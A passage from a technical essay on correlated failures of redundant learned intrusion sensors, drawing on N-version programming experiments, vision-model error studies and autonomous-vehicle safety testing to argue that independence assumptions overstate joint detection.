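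P(both fail) = average of θ² = q² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the programs fail independently only in that case. Their failures can coincide even if the programmers copy nothing from each other.

For cameras, θ is the chance of a miss in a given condition, which in the notional mix is 0.02 in easy conditions and 0.82 on wet nights. If two cameras are independent within each condition,

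P(both miss) = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068

The probability that both cameras miss an intruder is nearly seven times the 0.01 that independence would give. Camera 2 misses 68 percent of the intruders that camera 1 misses, because most of camera 1's misses happen on wet nights.

The two-condition mix is invented, but real detectors do vary this much. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports a drone detector that finds 87.5 percent of targets overall, but between 51.9 and 99.4 percent in individual recordings. In robotics, *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) similarly models a single hidden event that makes several perception errors more likely to occur together, to check how much error comes from multiplying their separate probabilities.

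The beta-factor and difficulty models can agree about two cameras but disagree about a longer row. A beta factor of about 0.66 gives the same probability as the difficulty model, 0.068, that two cameras both miss an intruder. For ten cameras all missing, the beta-factor model gives 0.066, but the difficulty model gives 0.014, because on a wet night each extra camera has its own 18 percent chance of detecting the intruder. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture such patterns, and this example supports them.

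Even 0.068 is probably too low a joint miss rate for cameras that run one model. Eckhardt and Lee draw a new program from the population for each version, whereas the site runs the same model on every camera. If that model cannot recognise a certain person in the rain from any angle, extra cameras do not improve the chance of detection, and the joint miss rate approaches the 0.10 of a single camera.

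### The claim that independence is conservative

*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the usual calculation of P_I as conservative because it simplifies uncertainties, uses cautious values for detection, and assumes statistical independence. For the third reason, the paper cites an earlier report from the same laboratory but gives no argument.

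The cautious values make the result conservative, but assuming independence usually makes it too optimistic. Eckhardt and Lee found that, for the shared errors they considered reasonable to expect, estimates based on independence "fail to be conservative". Snell and colleagues' bounds imply that the usual formula is safe only if the second sensor performs no worse than usual on intrusions the first one misses.

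Sensors with opposite weaknesses can meet that condition. Suppose a daylight camera misses 2 percent of intruders by day and 18 percent by night, and a thermal camera does the reverse. With equal hours of day and night, each misses 10 percent overall, but both miss the same intruder only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.4 percent, of the time. Assuming independence gives 1 percent, which is conservative here. Two copies of one model on similar cameras don't have opposite weaknesses.

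A fixed safety margin on each sensor's detection probability doesn't correct the error, because the margin has to grow with the number of sensors. At the notional site, the analyst would have to enter a P_D of 0.74 for each camera instead of 0.90 to get the joint miss rate of 0.068. With three cameras, the value would have to be 0.62.

### Separately written programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had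 to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the mechanism in the difficulty model.

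Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of inaccurate statements. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls dependent failure a robust finding that experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated.

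Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs drew a circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

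Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. Average failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 per million for the groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the failures of one bad program very well, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three had made.

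### Error patterns of vision models

Vision researchers measure shared errors with Cohen's κ, also called error consistency. It is 0 if two models are right and wrong on the same images no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they always are. When two cameras have the same miss rate q, κ converts directly into a joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = q² + κ × q × (1 − q)

For q = 0.1, a κ of 0.32 gives 0.039. The hypothetical mix of easy and hard conditions corresponds to a κ of 0.64.

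Repeated runs of one model show how consistent its errors are. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had each of six vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, follow paths through the same images three times. Agreement between runs, measured by κ, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong answer between 42 and 74 percent of the time. Two cameras receive different pictures of an intruder, so their failures may well be less dependent than those of repeated runs on the same image.

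Studies of image classifiers show that separately trained models also share errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found that their errors coincided more than those of different people. Networks of the same design agreed most, but those of different designs also agreed strongly. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that changing the training method hardly reduced this overlap. Networks trained mostly without labels erred on the same images as networks trained with labels.

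In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two copies of one network trained on very different images generally shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that ordinary classifiers make errors similar to one another's, while image-generating models used as classifiers make errors closer to those of people. All these models label whole images, so the studies are better evidence of what makes models' errors differ than of how often two person detectors miss the same person.

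A closer match is Nagao and Machida's (2026) comparison of object detectors, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They drove a simulated car through a virtual town and recorded 2,000 images with each of five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart. They ran either one detector on several cameras or several detectors on one camera, and counted how often every version was wrong about the same object, whether by missing it or by making a false detection.

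| Arrangement | Wrong in every version |
|---|---|
| One camera, one model (YOLOv8n) | 19.4% |
| Two cameras, same model | 15.5% |
| One camera, two models of the same family (YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n) | 15.6% |
| One camera, two models of different design (YOLOv8n and FCOS) | 7.8% |
| Five cameras, same model | 9.7% |
| One camera, five models of different design | 4.4% |

If the errors were independent, two versions would share about 4 percent of them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a measure called "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the gain expected under independence that a system achieves. By that measure, a second camera with the same model achieved roughly a quarter of that gain, and a second model of a different design achieved roughly 70 percent. A different model from the same family did no better than a second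 camera.

The cameras on the car saw almost the same picture, so perimeter cameras placed far apart might share fewer errors. But the simulator produced no dirty lenses or wet glare, which would affect all the models together. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more useful to a site than the percentages.

### Whether a second vendor's model buys independence

Using a second vendor's model makes failures somewhat more independent, but how much depends on what the vendors have in common. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, warn against mistaking independent development for diverse design. Two companies working separately may still start from the same public network and photographs. A site should ask each vendor which family the detector belongs to, which pretrained network it started from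 and which images trained it. If both name the same family and images, the second model mainly adds a second threshold.

Models with different designs can perform very differently in bad conditions. Rosales and colleagues drew lines across test pictures to imitate an obstructed view. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used older network, fell from 76 to 35 percent, while that of a vision transformer, a newer design, fell from 81 to 61 percent. The transformer still got 39 percent of the obstructed pictures wrong, so the two models would probably fail together on the hardest cases.

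On a wet night, both vendors' models receive the same poor picture, and differences in their design can't restore contrast that the camera never recorded. If they miss 82 percent of intruders on wet nights for that reason, the joint miss rate stays near 0.068 however different the models are. A site can use vendors' answers to identify where to expect shared misses, but it needs test crossings to measure them.

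### Paired crossings

In a paired crossing, one test intruder crosses camera 1's zone and then camera 2's on the same night, in the same clothes and with the same way of moving, as a real intruder on that path would. The tester records the two results as a single trial with four possible outcomes. The next pair should involve another person and preferably another night, because pairs by the same walker repeat themselves just as single crossings do. These are invented results from 300 pairs:

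| | Camera 2 detects | Camera 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 detects | 260 | 10 |
| Camera 1 misses | 10 | 20 |

Each camera detected 270 of 300 intruders, so separate records would give each a P_S of 0.90. If their failures were independent, we would expect both cameras to miss about three of the intruders, but both missed 20. Together they detected 93 percent, which supports a joint P_D of about 0.90 at 95 percent confidence if transmission and assessment always succeed. An analyst who multiplied the two miss rates would have estimated 0.99.

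Assuming that the cameras miss independently is tempting partly because it saves so much testing. If each camera detects 30 intruders out of 30, each test supports a P_S of 0.905, and multiplying the miss rates gives a joint P_D of 1 − 0.095², or 0.991. Without the assumption, the same 30 intruders support only 0.905 for the pair, because the tester has seen only 30 trials without a joint miss. Showing 0.99 directly takes 299 paired crossings without a joint miss. At ten minutes per crossing, that is about 50 hours instead of five.

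Even a pair with a true joint P_D of 0.999 would pass that longer test only 74 percent of the time. Three cameras credited with 0.999 would need 2,995 crossings of all three zones. Butler and Finelli make the same point about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at very high reliability.

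Refuting independence takes far fewer trials than proving it. Suppose the tester runs 30 pairs in randomly chosen conditions. If the cameras are independent and each misses one intruder in ten, the chance of two or more joint misses is about 4 percent. Under the notional mix of conditions, it is 61 percent. Two joint misses in 30 pairs are a good reason to stop multiplying the cameras' miss probabilities, but zero or one proves very little.

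The tester can save more crossings by testing in conditions where camera 1 is already known to be weak. If the notional figures are right, thirty pairs on wet nights would produce about 20 joint misses. They would also measure the joint P_D against an intruder who waits for rain, which is about 0.33 on the same figures. If no crossing produces a miss, decisive scores that drop on the same crossings at both cameras are a warning that the misses would coincide too.

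### Different models, different physics, staggered updates

In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, a study of digital reactor shutdown systems, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call diversity the main way to deal with shared software failure, but add that it makes systems more complex and may not address every cause. One design in the study runs one program in the first and third of four parallel divisions and a different program in the second and fourth. A perimeter can copy this by alternating two detectors along each path, so that an intruder meets both before the critical detection point. Each detector then needs its own test crossings and nuisance alarm count, and the two together need paired crossings.

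Using sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce shared failures further, because weather that blinds a camera may not affect a radar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to software versions developed by different methods. Applied to two sensors, the extended model gives a joint miss rate equal to the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties, which measures how far conditions that are hard for one sensor are also hard for the other.

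Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, turned this into a practical bound for a reactor protection system with one software channel and one hardware channel. Their method suits a camera paired with a radar. Suppose a radar misses 4 percent of intruders in easy conditions and 14 percent on wet nights, or 5 percent overall. The site knows that the camera misses 10 percent overall, but not in which conditions.

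1. List the conditions, with their frequency and the radar's miss rate in each.
2. Assign as many of the camera's misses as possible to the condition where the radar is weakest. Wet nights make up 10 percent of the time, so they can absorb all of the camera's misses, which means that the camera misses everyone then.
3. If any of the camera's misses are left over, assign them to the radar's next weakest condition, and so on.
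4. Add up the joint misses. Here they are 0.10 × 0.14, or 0.014.

If the two sensors failed independently, the joint miss rate would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. The camera's actual pattern of misses at the notional site gives about 0.012, so the bound is conservative but not unreasonable. If the radar missed 5 percent in every condition, the joint miss rate would be exactly 0.005, however the camera's misses were spread across conditions. A sensor with steady performance is therefore a good partner for a learned sensor, even if its P_S is unimpressive. The method assumes that the two sensors fail independently within each condition, and Bishop and colleagues warn that the bound is too optimistic if they do not.

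Radar is probably the sensor most independent of a video model. Lidar does not need daylight, but it is an optical sensor, so fog and heavy rain can affect it and a camera at the same time. A thermal camera also works in the dark, but its alarms often come from a trained person detector, which may have the same trouble with unusual postures as the detector on a daylight camera.

Sandia's DMA algorithm relies on this kind of diversity. Russell, Stern and Blemel (2022), in *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"*, show a 15-hour recording with many raw radar alarms, in which DMA raised only two, both for people crossing the zone. Their slides and the abstract of Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* both list machine learning among DMA's methods, so DMA seems to be a learned sensor itself, at least in the versions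 they describe.

The algorithm that decides whether the radar and camera signals look like a person or like moving foliage is another shared component. The two sensors may fail separately, but if the algorithm is wrong about an intruder, DMA raises no alarm even if both sensors detected the intruder. Crossing tests that count only DMA's final alarms include this effect, but multiplying the miss rates of the radar and the camera leaves it out.

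Staggered updates protect against a narrower risk, that a new version is worse than the old one. The site installs the new version on every other camera and updates the rest only after testing is complete. The site has to run test crossings on the updated cameras during this period, because a few weeks without intruders give no evidence of misses. Staggering does not protect against a weakness that both versions inherited from the same training images.

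| Remedy | What it separates | What the cameras still share |
|---|---|---|
| Second model of the same family | Some of the weights | Most error patterns, light, weather |
| Second model of different design and training data | Many error patterns | Poor pictures, server, the intruder |
| Radar beside the camera | Dependence on light and appearance | Fusion software, power, network |
| Staggered updates | Faults in one new version | Everything both versions inherited |

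The benefits of these remedies are additive, but a site that can afford only one should probably choose the radar. In the notional example, radar removes the largest group of failures, those on wet nights, which a second video model would barely reduce.

### "Or" and "and" rules

When two sensors watch the same ground, the site must choose whether to raise an alarm if either one responds (an "or" rule) or only if both do (an "and" rule). Cameras in successive zones of a path effectively follow an "or" rule, since one timely alarm alerts the guards.

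Shared failure affects the rules in opposite directions. If j is the probability that both miss, the "or" rule misses with probability j and the "and" rule with probability 2q − j. More sharing therefore makes "or" worse and "and" better at detection. Nuisance alarms behave the other way round. Suppose each camera misses 10 percent of intruders and raises 1.5 nuisance alarms a day:

| | Misses, "or" | Misses, "and" | Nuisance alarms a day, "or" | Nuisance alarms a day, "and" |
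|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 0.01 | 0.19 | 3.0 | Almost none |
| Joint misses of 0.068, half of nuisance alarms shared | 0.068 | 0.132 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Everything shared | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Sites choose the "or" rule to catch more intruders and the "and" rule to reduce nuisance alarms. When both cameras run one model, both benefits are smaller than they would be if the cameras' errors were independent, because the model repeats its errors, missing the same person or mistaking the same fox for a person on both cameras. In the last row, the second camera changes nothing under either rule.

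If the cameras failed independently, a two-out-of-three vote would miss only 2.8 percent of intruders. In the notional mix it misses 9.3 percent, hardly better than one camera. On wet nights it is worse than one camera, missing 91 percent instead of 82, because when each camera usually misses, a majority is even more likely to miss. Rosales and colleagues saw something similar when they combined 14 image classifiers in all 364 possible groups of three. Majority voting left most groups less accurate than their best member, while averaging the models' scores before deciding did better.

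The choice of rule is therefore part of the joint test. Nagao and Machida recommend measuring how often all versions are wrong together, and how often all are right together, before choosing a rule. No vote can correct an error that every version makes, so these shared errors limit how well any rule can perform. In a paired crossing, the tester can get both figures from the same four counts if the system logs each camera's result separately. If the system logs only the fused alarm, the tester cannot tell whether one camera or two detected the intruder, and would have to repeat the crossings to evaluate another rule.

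## What the testing of autonomous-vehicle perception teaches

Driverless cars are the closest large precedent for a learned sensor at a secured site. They use trained models to detect people, missing a pedestrian can be fatal, and serious misses are too rare for testers to see many. Engineers have argued for a decade about how to prove such a system is good enough, and by mid-2026 one company's cars had driven enough miles without a driver to check some of the arguments.

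### The mileage argument

By 2015 Google's 55 test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how many miles would show that such cars kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With a death rate of F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is the zero-miss rule with miles in place of crossings:

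n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for harder claims, and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths:

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
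|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with none in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate measured to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance that the test shows it | 11 billion | 161 million |

If autonomous vehicles had a death rate only 5 percent lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. Even this estimate assumes that the human rate is known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

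*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial distribution, but it matters for a car that is much safer than human drivers. If a car halves the death rate, RAND's formula gives an even chance of proving an improvement after about 500 million miles, in which we would expect fewer than three deaths. An exact calculation raises that to about 840 million miles.

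Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. Waymo has since accumulated most of its miles in something like a very large pilot study, carrying paying passengers while still gathering evidence of safety.

### Older proofs about software

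Software engineers had run into the same problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

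They also considered whether developers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the program's reliability from the trend in failures. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains a detector after each miss has a similar problem, because the easy faults are found first and each remaining one takes longer to find than the one before.

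Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. Take a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and has watched a system run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

with the integral taken over all positive λ. A year without a failure supports an even bet on another year. To claim more than that, the tester needs evidence from somewhere other than the running time.

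Developers do have other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one contributor recalled revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues. Nobody would build a car without precautions, so a developer already has some confidence in it before it goes on the road, and they asked how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. This approach is fairer to the developer, but it relies heavily on the prior, which can dominate the conclusion, as the vendor's 200 crossings did in the Bayesian example.

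These limits apply only partly to an intrusion sensor. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. A perimeter camera partly fits this exception. It meets almost no real intruders, and a test crossing takes minutes. Its target is also far lower, since 29 crossings without a miss are enough to support a P_S of 0.90. The limits apply again when an analyst multiplies the miss rates of several cameras, because confirming the product directly takes thousands of crossings.

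### Restricted conditions, staged release and three standards

Nobody could prove in advance that autonomous cars were safe everywhere, so companies limited where the cars drive. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds, weather and hours the operational design domain. Waymo began with surface streets, and none of the cities in its published analysis has much snow. It opened freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. A year later it offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A limited release produces data about a new condition while exposing few people to it.

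Standards bodies worked on what a developer should show before each step. The older standard for cars, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a failed chip. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the scene. A triggering condition is something in the scene that exposes such a weakness, such as low sun or a pedestrian half hidden by a sign. The developer sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then has to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. For a pedestrian detector, this means writing down the known limitations of the sensor and the model, testing the triggering conditions against criteria set beforehand, and then looking for unlisted conditions, for instance by long drives on varied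 roads.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the trained model itself. The developer derives the model's requirements from what the car must do, such as detect a pedestrian at a given distance, and defines the range of inputs over which those requirements must hold. The developer must also set requirements for the training and test data, look for gaps in the data, and argue from the evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. Much of this would apply to a person detector on a fence line with little change.

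UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe tests. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, which the developer must address or justify leaving out. The perception items cover how the system classifies objects, how it handles objects that fit no category, where the data came from, and whether several sensors could fail together. The standard also requires independent assessment and measurements after release that would reveal wrong assumptions.

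None of the three specifies an acceptable miss rate, so a developer could comply with all of them and still have a detector that misses too many people. They are useful because they make omissions visible. A test plan for camera 1 that followed UL 4600 would have to include a reason for not testing a crawler on a wet night.

### Multiplying the failure rates of two subsystems

Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, estimated that proving safety directly would take 30 billion miles of driving. To avoid this, it builds one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, an arrangement it calls True Redundancy. Each subsystem has to construct a complete picture of the road by itself. If each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the errors are independent, both err in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Confirming the error rate of each subsystem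 separately takes about 30,000 hours of testing without an error, while confirming the combined rate directly takes about 300 million.

Because full independence is a strong assumption, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires only that the probability of a joint error be at most a constant c times the product of the separate error probabilities. The saving in test miles depends on c, and is nearly as large as under full independence if c is 2 or 3.

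Different physics should keep c small, but the two subsystems drive through the same weather and meet the same odd objects. Suppose heavy rain falls in 1 percent of hours, and half of each subsystem's errors happen then. Each errs 0.005 times an hour in the rain and about 0.00005 times an hour otherwise. Even if they are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

0.01 × 0.005² + 0.99 × 0.00005² ≈ 0.00000025

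or once in four million hours, which makes c about 25. This is the varying-difficulty model again, and its effect is larger here than for the notional cameras, because the rarer the errors are, the more a small shared cause adds in proportion.

Nobody can measure c directly at these rates, because showing that the joint rate is below one in 100 million hours takes the same 300 million hours of driving, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles an hour, that the argument was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

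A developer can measure c for the more common errors. If each subsystem misses 1 percent of pedestrians at some distance, 100,000 pedestrians would produce about ten joint misses under independence and about 250 if c were 25. A city fleet soon passes that many people. We can only guess whether c is the same for the rare errors that kill people. Measurements on cameras alone are discouraging, since the errors of even differently designed detectors were far from independent on Nagao and Machida's simulated car. Radar and lidar should do better than a second camera model, but developers would need to measure how much better on the sensors in question.

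A secured site can measure its joint miss rate more easily than a car maker can. Its sensors miss around one intruder in ten, so a few hundred paired crossings are enough to measure the joint rate at the level that matters, without multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These are approximate counts for some of the outcomes:

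| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance explains very little of this. Even the upper confidence bound for a count of three serious crashes is under eight, which is still about 86 percent below the human figure. The choices behind the human figure matter more. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of surface street that it uses, and weights the human rate by the areas where its cars drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same approach for the first 56.7 million of those miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.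 The human injury rate also includes an upward correction, because people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because it lacked data on when people drive.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without an injury, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Waymo's 82 percent. The reduction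 was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin the cars crashed more often than people did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

The mileage argument still holds for deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would not quite show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. For injuries, the fleet long ago passed the distances in Kalra and Paddock's table, and the evidence fully meets their standard.

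The comparison pools every software release since driverless service began. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it judges each new release before deployment through its own safety case. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Pooling gives a good estimate of how the programme has affected road safety, but a much weaker one of how the current version behaves in a scene that few earlier versions met.

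### Construction zones on the freeway

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. The California Department of Motor Vehicles imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country and took corrective action. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from driving into construction zones, according to a report linked in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

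On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the department barred the company from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED that it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment present. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

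The 82 percent is consistent with this because the comparison leaves out freeways. A good average on city streets gave no assurance about freeways, and many more city miles would have given none either. The failures also did not show up in the outcome that Waymo counts, because a car that drives past the cones and hits nobody adds a few safe miles to its record. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* wrote more generally that net failure rates miss "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving behaviour and risk that moves from one group of people to another.

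Three cars entering one closure is what an engineer would expect from a common-mode failure. Cars in one fleet run closely related software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, and the errors of a company's 4,000 cars are not independent.

The recurrence shows how hard it is to confirm a repair. If the cars still entered one closure in 20 after a software change, they would get through ten staged closures without an error 60 percent of the time. Supporting an error rate below 1 percent would take 299 varied closures without an error. The variety probably matters more than the number, because closures differ in cones, signs, lighting and crew behaviour. Waymo's tests between May and July are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair was too narrow or the test too small.

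### What carries over to a secured site

Autonomous vehicles and intrusion sensors differ most in exposure. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a fault that affects one ride in 100,000 turns up about five times a week. At a site with one intrusion every ten years, a camera that misses one intruder in ten misses one per century on average. Almost all of a site's exposure to intruders therefore comes from staged crossings.

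Car fleets and intrusion sensors differ in the kind of feedback they produce as well as the amount. A crash leaves damage, and US rules require the company to report it, whereas a missed intruder may leave no evidence. The site does collect plenty of evidence about nuisance alarms, because each one reaches an operator. At 1.5 a day, camera 1 produces about 550 a year. If a developer tunes the model on these alarms, the tuning only pushes it towards fewer alarms, and there is no data on how many intruders it has stopped detecting. A car fleet records both kinds of error, needless braking as well as collisions.

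Unlike an intrusion sensor, a robotaxi rarely faces an adversary who gains by making it fail. Pranks do happen, and *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that someone had arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to one San Francisco street. An average such as the 82 percent is therefore a fair summary of robotaxi performance across cities and crash types, but an intruder can choose the conditions where a sensor performs worst. If the Insurance Institute's four cities were four zones of a fence, path analysis would need the figure for Austin. It would also need the figure for construction zones, which make up a tiny share of all miles but which an adversary could imitate with a few cones.

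Limits on operating conditions transfer well to intrusion sensors, except that a site must stay protected outside those limits. Waymo can withdraw from freeways within days and lose only revenue, whereas a site is still a target in fog. Every condition outside the camera's tested range therefore needs another sensor or a guard, and someone has to notice when that condition begins. Staged release transfers less well, because running a new model on one camera for its first months measures only its nuisance alarms unless people also make test crossings.

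The vehicle standards are probably the most useful thing to borrow. A list of triggering conditions under ISO 21448 is similar to the library of defeat methods that the IAEA already recommends, but it starts from the sensor's weaknesses rather than the intruder's tactics. An assessor of a learned sensor needs both, because someone who thinks only about tactics may overlook a posture that was missing from the training images. A site could also use the data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 to request specific documents from its vendor.

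Sites could also pool evidence, as in autonomous-vehicle testing. Twenty sites that run the same model version, threshold and type of camera might stage 15 crossings each, for a total of 300, in more kinds of weather and against more backgrounds than any one site could offer. Crossings at the same site would not be fully independent, so the pooled bound would need the correction for clustering. Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Waymo lets anyone download its list of crashes, but a list of the intruders that a shared detector missed would be useful to attackers, so the operators would have to protect it as carefully as the sites themselves.

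## Entering the results in the path analysis

After the tests, a site has a record of crossings for each sensor, sorted by condition and way of moving, and perhaps some paired crossings. EASI, the hand formula for the probability of interruption (P_I), accepts only one detection probability per sensor. The analyst has to reduce the record to that number and can lose most of what the testers learned.

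### Which value to enter

Suppose a sensor detected 30 intruders out of 30. The analyst could enter the observed share, 1.00, a best estimate slightly below it, or 0.90, the value the test demonstrated at 95 percent confidence. Analysts habitually enter 0.90, and the figure is also common in worked examples. *The development of multi-path adversary analysis tool for vulnerability assessment* (Andiwijayakusuma, Mardhi and colleagues, 2021) analyses a hypothetical research reactor in which four of the nine elements on the weakest path have a P_D of exactly 0.90.

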